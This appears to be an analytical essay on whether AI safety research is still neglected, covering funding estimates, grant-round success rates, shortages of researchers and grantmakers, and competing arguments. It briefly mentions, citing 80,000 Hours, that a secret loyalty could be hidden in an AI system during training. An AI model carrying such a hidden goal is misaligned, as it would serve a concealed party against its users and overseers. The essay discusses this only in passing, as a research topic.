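Even a large gap between actual and optimal spending doesn't show that the next grant is a good one. Jones assumed rather than measured how effective spending would be, then calculated how much to spend if the money went to work of that quality. A grant for research that would have happened anyway achieves nothing, whether the field has 0.03% or 90% of its optimal budget. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* feared that suddenly spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing, because many people in the field already accuse one another of increasing the risk.

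A donor also has different alternatives from a government. Jones weighs safety against ordinary consumption, so saving a life for $10 million counts as worthwhile. Another commenter pointed out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, or 2,000 times less. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was using standard government cost-benefit analysis to persuade policymakers, which is a different task from choosing between charities.

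Whether AI safety beats those charities depends almost entirely on how effective the spending is assumed to be. By Wiblin's scores, an extra $10 million in 2017 would have reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points. In a world of 8 billion people, that is about $4 per life saved on average. Under Jones's main assumptions, spending a year of American GDP would reduce the chance by 0.25 percentage points, which is more than $1.5 million per life saved. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 400,000, far more than any uncertainty about how much the field was spending.

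The two curves also differ on how the field's growth affects the value of the next dollar. With logarithmic returns, Wiblin's $4 would rise to about $700 when the field reaches $1.78 billion a year. In Jones's function, a few billion dollars is so small a share of GDP that the value of the next dollar hardly changes between 2016 and 2026. Neither curve is based on data about AI safety, so even a perfect count of past spending could not show which is more accurate.

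### Five tests of whether neglect has ended

Rockwell asked in 2023 what would show that AI safety was no longer neglected. People answer that question differently partly because they use different tests:

- A small absolute total. Neglect ends when spending or staff reaches some chosen level. Jackson Wagner, a commenter on Rockwell's post, would expect something like the effort against climate change, with governments spending hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps tens of thousands of people working on strategy and law. This is the easiest test to apply, but the level is arbitrary.
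- A small share beside capabilities. Neglect ends when safety gets a large enough part of the money for AI, though not all capability spending creates a need for more safety research.
- Less money than other causes of equal merit. Here neglect ends when a dollar for AI safety does no more good than a dollar for the best alternatives. Someone has to judge the merit of each cause, and the answer changes if the other causes gain or lose money.
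- Less money than the optimum. Spending could rise a hundredfold and still fail this test, or pass it at once if the risk turned out to be very low.
- A high marginal value. Neglect ends when good projects no longer lack money or, where researchers are scarcer, people.

A field that spends $2 billion a year is no longer tiny, but its spending may still be far below the optimum. It may also have run out of good projects that can use more money. Public attention is a separate matter from spending. Carl Shulman, another commenter, noted that governments continued to treat pandemic prevention as a low priority even after Covid-19, and that AI safety had always received more media coverage than work.

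Linch proposed a way to compare AI safety with biosecurity, meaning work to prevent catastrophic pandemics. He estimated that the world spent about $1 billion a year, adjusted for quality, on the most extreme biological risks. With logarithmic returns, a dollar does equal good in both fields when

*R*(AI) = *m* × *R*(biosecurity),

where *m* is how many times more important and tractable AI safety is, taking the two together. If *m* is 1, the fields are level when AI safety also receives $1 billion a year. Linch's own example used an *m* of 10, which puts the level point at $10 billion. With an *m* of 100, it would be $100 billion.

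In his example, he still treated $1 billion as the point at which a generally talented person with a moderate advantage in biosecurity should choose it over AI safety. That seems too early by the formula, since an average person would still do ten times as much good in AI safety. To make up the difference, the person would need a tenfold advantage in biosecurity, which is possible for someone exceptionally well suited to the field but is more than moderate.

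The calculation also assumes that biosecurity funding stays at $1 billion, which Linch thought unlikely. If that funding doubled, the level point for AI safety would double too. He added that AI safety might still be extremely neglected in absolute terms at $10 billion a year.

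## What applicants, funders and critics have said about shortage

People who run grant rounds see the projects that go unfunded, which spending totals leave out. Their accounts are the most direct evidence on whether an extra dollar would have paid for good work. But funders also have a stake in the answer, because they would like to think their money made a difference.

### The grant round of 2015

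The Future of Life Institute (2015) received about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total, though it had given researchers short notice and the topic was unusual. Expert reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter, about 75 teams, to submit full proposals. Thirty-seven teams, or one applicant in eight, won grants. Tegmark announced about $7 million in funding, 7% of the amount requested.

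Open Philanthropy followed the selection closely because it was considering adding its own money. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Musk's donation provided only $6 million for the round. After reading the first applications, Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that FLI would have to reject some promising ones. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, which its staff thought would let the panel fund all the proposals it considered strongest.

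If the staff were right, about $1.2 million was enough to cover the shortage, although applicants had asked for $93 million more than they received. The staff had also found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than they had expected from FLI's poll of reviewers.

But the finalists' budgets may have understated what good research would cost. FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. GiveWell thought this pressure might be one reason some strong teams at leading institutions withdrew and deep learning was under-represented among the winners.

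The terms of Musk's gift made the shortage worse. FLI had to pay out exactly $2 million in each of three years, while many applicants wanted money for only one or two. If half of the first year's money had gone to one-year projects, FLI would have had $1 million left over in each of the next two years, but it couldn't have used it to start more projects in the first year. Open Philanthropy's grant avoided this problem, and Open Philanthropy staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

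### What a rejection shows

Later rounds had even lower success rates:

| Grant round | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2015 | about 300 | 37 | 12% |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants, UK | over 300 | 20 | under 7% |
| Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 | under 8% |

The Systemic AI Safety Grants paid up to £200,000 each for research on protecting infrastructure and public systems that use AI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The figures for the Alignment Project come from the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project's £27 million was about five times what FLI awarded in 2015, but its applicants' success rate was more than a third lower because so many more people applied.

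Neither a low success rate nor a large amount requested proves that money is short. A fund that advertised less would have a higher success rate with the same budget. The success rate can also be high when money is short, if researchers who expect a rejection don't apply.

Projects near the cut-off are more informative, because a slightly larger budget would fund them. According to Coefficient Giving's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), about eight of FLI's 37 projects had been below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

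This is the best evidence that good work would have gone unfunded in 2015, but it is weak. The foundation was assessing its own grant after only a year, and a project can go well without making AI any safer. Some of the eight might have been funded anyway if FLI had made other grants smaller.

The same update suggests that money was not always the constraint. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism who would have been somewhat likely to do similar projects anyway. Staff had also become more worried about researchers describing their existing work as AI safety to get grants. Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the round before joining Open Philanthropy, picked out four projects as the best for the growth of the field. He thought another nine, about a quarter of the awards, were promising and unlikely to have happened without the round, though he had relatively low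 confidence in his judgements.

In the Alignment Project, 41 of the 101 shortlisted teams received no funding. They had passed a check for relevance and feasibility, and the institute's staff had helped them improve their plans and budgets. At the average award of £450,000, funding them all would have cost about £18 million. Reviewers may have had good reasons to turn many of them down, so £18 million is an upper limit on the shortage among shortlisted teams.

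Extra money probably increased the number of awards, since the project's original budget would have paid for only about 33 grants of average size.

Some funders have no fixed budget. When Coefficient Giving invited proposals for technical safety research in 2025, it expected to spend about $40 million over five months but had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. A rejection from such a funder mostly reflects how high its standards are, so a larger budget wouldn't change the decision, even if the rejection was a mistake.

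### Money and researchers, 2016 to 2022

In 2016 Karnofsky believed that some organisations could use substantially more money, and a year later Wiblin thought that researchers were scarcer than funding. These views are compatible, because a few donors had more money than they could quickly find uses for, while some groups that those donors had not yet assessed, or did not favour, were short of money.

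Wiblin's standard for technical researchers helps to explain the shortage of people. He thought the work suited those who could complete a doctorate at a top-20 programme in computer science or a similar subject, whether or not they had a doctorate. So few people had written anything in strategy research that he thought a single paper could be a huge contribution.

An earlier shortage of money can also cause a shortage of researchers, because few people train for a field that offers no jobs. FLI's grants didn't create many jobs. Coefficient Giving noted with some surprise that many of the projects had about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

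By 2022 the field had more jobs, but it lacked experienced people to train newcomers. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of AI risk that year, named mentoring as a bottleneck when a reader asked why only 300 people worked on the problem after so many years of effort. The field had barely existed ten years earlier, so it had few senior researchers, and teaching took time away from their research. More funding could not quickly increase their number.

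When FTX collapsed that November, money became scarce again for the groups that lost grants or had to return them. Mentors were still scarce, so the field was short of both for a while. Which shortage mattered more depended on whether an organisation was trying to hire or to pay its existing staff.

### Training places and grantmakers in 2026

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), the largest training programme in the field, is now very hard to get into. It began as a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019. According to Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. That implies roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applications per cohort.

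So the field no longer has trouble attracting people who want to work in it. The acceptance rate, like that of a grant round, doesn't show how many of those turned away would have become good researchers. But MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. With two cohorts a year, that would mean at least 160 new people annually, equal to more than a quarter of the 604 technical researchers in McAleese's 2025 count. If the rate holds, the shortage of junior researchers that Wiblin described has largely ended, though the shortage of experienced ones may not have.

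Funders now report a shortage of grantmakers, the people who find and assess projects. In January 2026 Coefficient Giving closed its open call for work on AI governance. It explained in its *Request for Proposals* that it wanted its staff to spend more time looking for important gaps themselves, and that it still expected its giving in this area to grow.

A grantmaker who left the foundation's governance team around that time had regularly seen proposals that plausibly deserved money wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them properly. After 20 minutes' research, the former grantmaker estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were doing this work for AI safety, and worried that they could not distribute all the money likely to arrive. The former grantmaker was trying to recruit grantmakers and was about to join another funder, but the account of rejected proposals is first-hand.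 A rejection in 2026 may therefore be weak evidence about either the project or the budget.

Staff lists for the main funders, compiled in August, include 109 people working on AI safety, though not all of them assess grants. Their workloads are very uneven. Coefficient Giving had 70 people for an expected $1 billion in 2026, or about $14 million per person, while the OpenAI Foundation had two people for an estimated $250 million, or $125 million per person.

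### Whether funders can place the new money well

The jump in Coefficient Giving's commitments since 2025 shows that it can commit money quickly by making large grants, even when staff time is short. Its awards to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI total almost $300 million, and assessing three organisations takes far less time than assessing a thousand individuals who each want $300,000.

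This moves part of the problem to the recipients, which must now find good staff and projects for the money. It also does little for people who need small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which serves many of them, gives only about $3 million a year by one recent estimate, and in August it was warning applicants of possible delays. An independent researcher could therefore have trouble raising $30,000 in a year when a large organisation raised $70 million.

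Donors are likely to rely on the existing funders for advice. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient Giving said it was excited about moving more philanthropic money "off the sidelines" and had raised more than $300 million from other donors in the last few years. That money was for global health and wellbeing, where charities can often measure their results, so it is weak evidence of how well the foundation could place a similar amount in AI safety.

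Others in the field think that hiring more grantmakers won't be enough, because a system in which a few people choose projects in advance needs more staff every time the money grows. Some expect a sudden, large increase in funding to go to groups that are already well known. One critic looked up the backgrounds of AI safety grantmakers and found few who had worked in philanthropy outside effective altruism. Campos and Schiff report a related criticism, that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". If so, several funders may overlook the same good project for the same reason, and adding another funder with similar staff would not help much.

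Another worry is that new donors from AI companies will mainly support uncontroversial research that the companies would have paid for anyway, so that a large increase in grants would lead to a much smaller increase in research. Nobody can check this until the donors have made their grants. Open Philanthropy noticed the same problem in 2017, when it suspected some researchers of relabeling their existing work.

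### How 80,000 Hours changed its wording

80,000 Hours has described the neglect of AI safety in similar words for ten years, while its figures have changed a great deal:

| Edition | Description | People | Annual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, April 2016 | "mostly neglected" | – | well under $10 million |
| Profile, 2017 | "highly neglected" | fewer than 100 | $9 million |
| Profile, 2022 | "very neglected" | around 300 | around $50 million in 2020 |
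| Career guide, 2026 | "far too few people" | around 1,000 | $1 billion |

The figures don't all cover the same work. Hilton estimated that 300 people worked on the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, about two-thirds of them on technical research, with a 90% confidence interval of around 100 to 1,500. The guide's figure of 1,000 is for people working on alignment and control. The $1 billion figure comes from a chart that compares it with $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics and $100 billion for climate change, so it is evidently rounded.

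Even so, money has grown faster than the workforce. From 2017 to 2026, spending in these editions rose about 110-fold and the number of people at least tenfold, so average spending per person rose from roughly $90,000 to $1 million. Higher pay and computing costs could explain part of this, and some of the $1 billion probably pays for people outside the 1,000. The trend still fits a field where money has become easier to find than people.

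On 80,000 Hours' scale for neglectedness, $1 billion a year scores 4 out of 12, compared with the 8 that Wiblin gave the problem in 2017. Despite the lower score, 80,000 Hours still puts loss of control of advanced AI at the top of its list, nearly tied with AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics. It now considers the problem much more urgent, noting that the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for the time until artificial general intelligence is created has fallen from 50 years to five since 2020.

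The guide acknowledges that the risks "have become less neglected" and asks whether stranger and more obscure problems might now be more pressing, as AI safety was in 2015. In 2017, 80,000 Hours told readers that the easiest discoveries in AI safety were still available to them. It now says readers could be among the first 10,000 people to help humanity through the transition to advanced AI, a much weaker claim about how few others are involved.

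### The case that neglect ended in 2023

The strongest evidence for 2023 is that people with power began to take the risk seriously. That year, hundreds of AI scientists signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. 80,000 Hours notes that the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited AI researchers, and the chief executives of the three leading AI companies. The British government also announced its £100 million taskforce. Campos and Schiff say the effort to reduce extreme risks went from a niche movement to a mainstream one in the 2020s, after generative AI became popular.

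Attention to AI safety had grown by 2023, when many of the leading AI researchers whom Karnofsky had hoped to involve were warning the public. But people could sign a statement without committing any money, and most of the growth in philanthropic commitments came only in 2025 and 2026. Companies could also withdraw their support, as OpenAI did from its Superalignment team.

Neither Campos and Schiff nor 80,000 Hours concludes that the field stopped being neglected in 2023. 80,000 Hours says that everyone seems to be talking about AI, but surprisingly few people are working on its worst risks.

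### The case that parts of the field are still neglected

80,000 Hours estimates that only tens of people focus directly on preventing someone from using AI to seize or concentrate power, and that only a handful work on how society should treat AI systems that might be conscious. In the 2015 review by Karnofsky's foundation, Amodei had already suggested that AI's effect on the balance of power between states might be one of the most understudied and serious risks. The review's staff had the impression that neither MIRI nor FHI had made such dangers a major focus.

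These estimates are plausible, but they are small partly because they divide the field into small pieces. Some alignment research also helps with concentration of power. 80,000 Hours describes how someone could hide a secret loyalty in an AI system during training, and researchers who learn to detect hidden goals would make that harder, whatever problem they say they work on. Counting only specialists in concentration of power therefore makes it look more neglected than it is.

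Critics also see a gap in funding for political advocacy. One argues that research charities now have plenty of money while lobbying groups are still short of it, and that individual donors should give to the lobbying groups instead. This is plausible because American tax law limits lobbying by charities that can receive tax-deductible donations, so a large increase in charitable giving could leave lobbying groups almost as short of money as before. That would be a loss only if their campaigns would lead to good laws, and in 2016 Karnofsky was already worried that more publicity could bring premature or counterproductive regulation.

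### The case that the field is far too small

80,000 Hours bases this claim on the stakes. It calculates in its guide that a one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone is equivalent to saving about 80 million lives. On that basis, a field of 1,000 people is tiny compared with the millions who work on climate change or global health.

The argument holds only if those people can reduce the risk. 80,000 Hours accepts that progress is much harder to measure here than in global health and that people disagree radically about what to do, but it believes many concrete projects are likely to help at least a bit. That supports further growth but doesn't show how much, and Jones's estimates of the right amount of spending range from nothing to a large share of GDP.

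The field also looks less tiny when compared by number of researchers than by money. 80,000 Hours thinks that probably fewer than 10,000 researchers work on the most advanced AI systems. With 1,000 people working on alignment and control, that would be fewer than ten such researchers for each safety researcher, although the two groups overlap. The ratio of AI investment to safety spending is in the hundreds, even on the lowest of the broad investment measures for 2026. Someone who thinks researchers matter more than data centres has less reason to be alarmed by the field's size.

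### The case that AI safety was never neglected

Some critics think the risk is too remote to deserve much money. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, compared worrying about an AI takeover to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". If he was right, the $3 million spent that year was more than enough. His objection is about how important and urgent the problem is, so it doesn't contradict the claim that few people were working on it.

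Other critics want more attention to the harm that AI already does through biased decisions, surveillance or lost jobs. Campos and Schiff describe a division between this community, usually called AI ethics, and the one concerned with extreme risks, which some critics consider speculative. If both depend on the same donors, funding AI safety could leave less money for AI ethics.

The available evidence doesn't suggest that AI ethics lost out in government or universities. Campos and Schiff find that AI ethics has been unusually successful at attracting policymakers' attention for such a new subject, and that government AI strategies very commonly include large sections on ethics. Academic research on reliability, bias and explainability also produced far more papers than alignment research did. But policy documents and papers don't show who received donations, and the large foundations in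 this history deliberately favoured extreme risks. The critics may therefore be right that present harms got too little foundation money.

The two communities also want some of the same things, including independent audits of AI systems and protection against manipulation. Funding an auditor who tests models for bias and dangerous capabilities would help both communities, and a funder could reasonably count the money under either heading.
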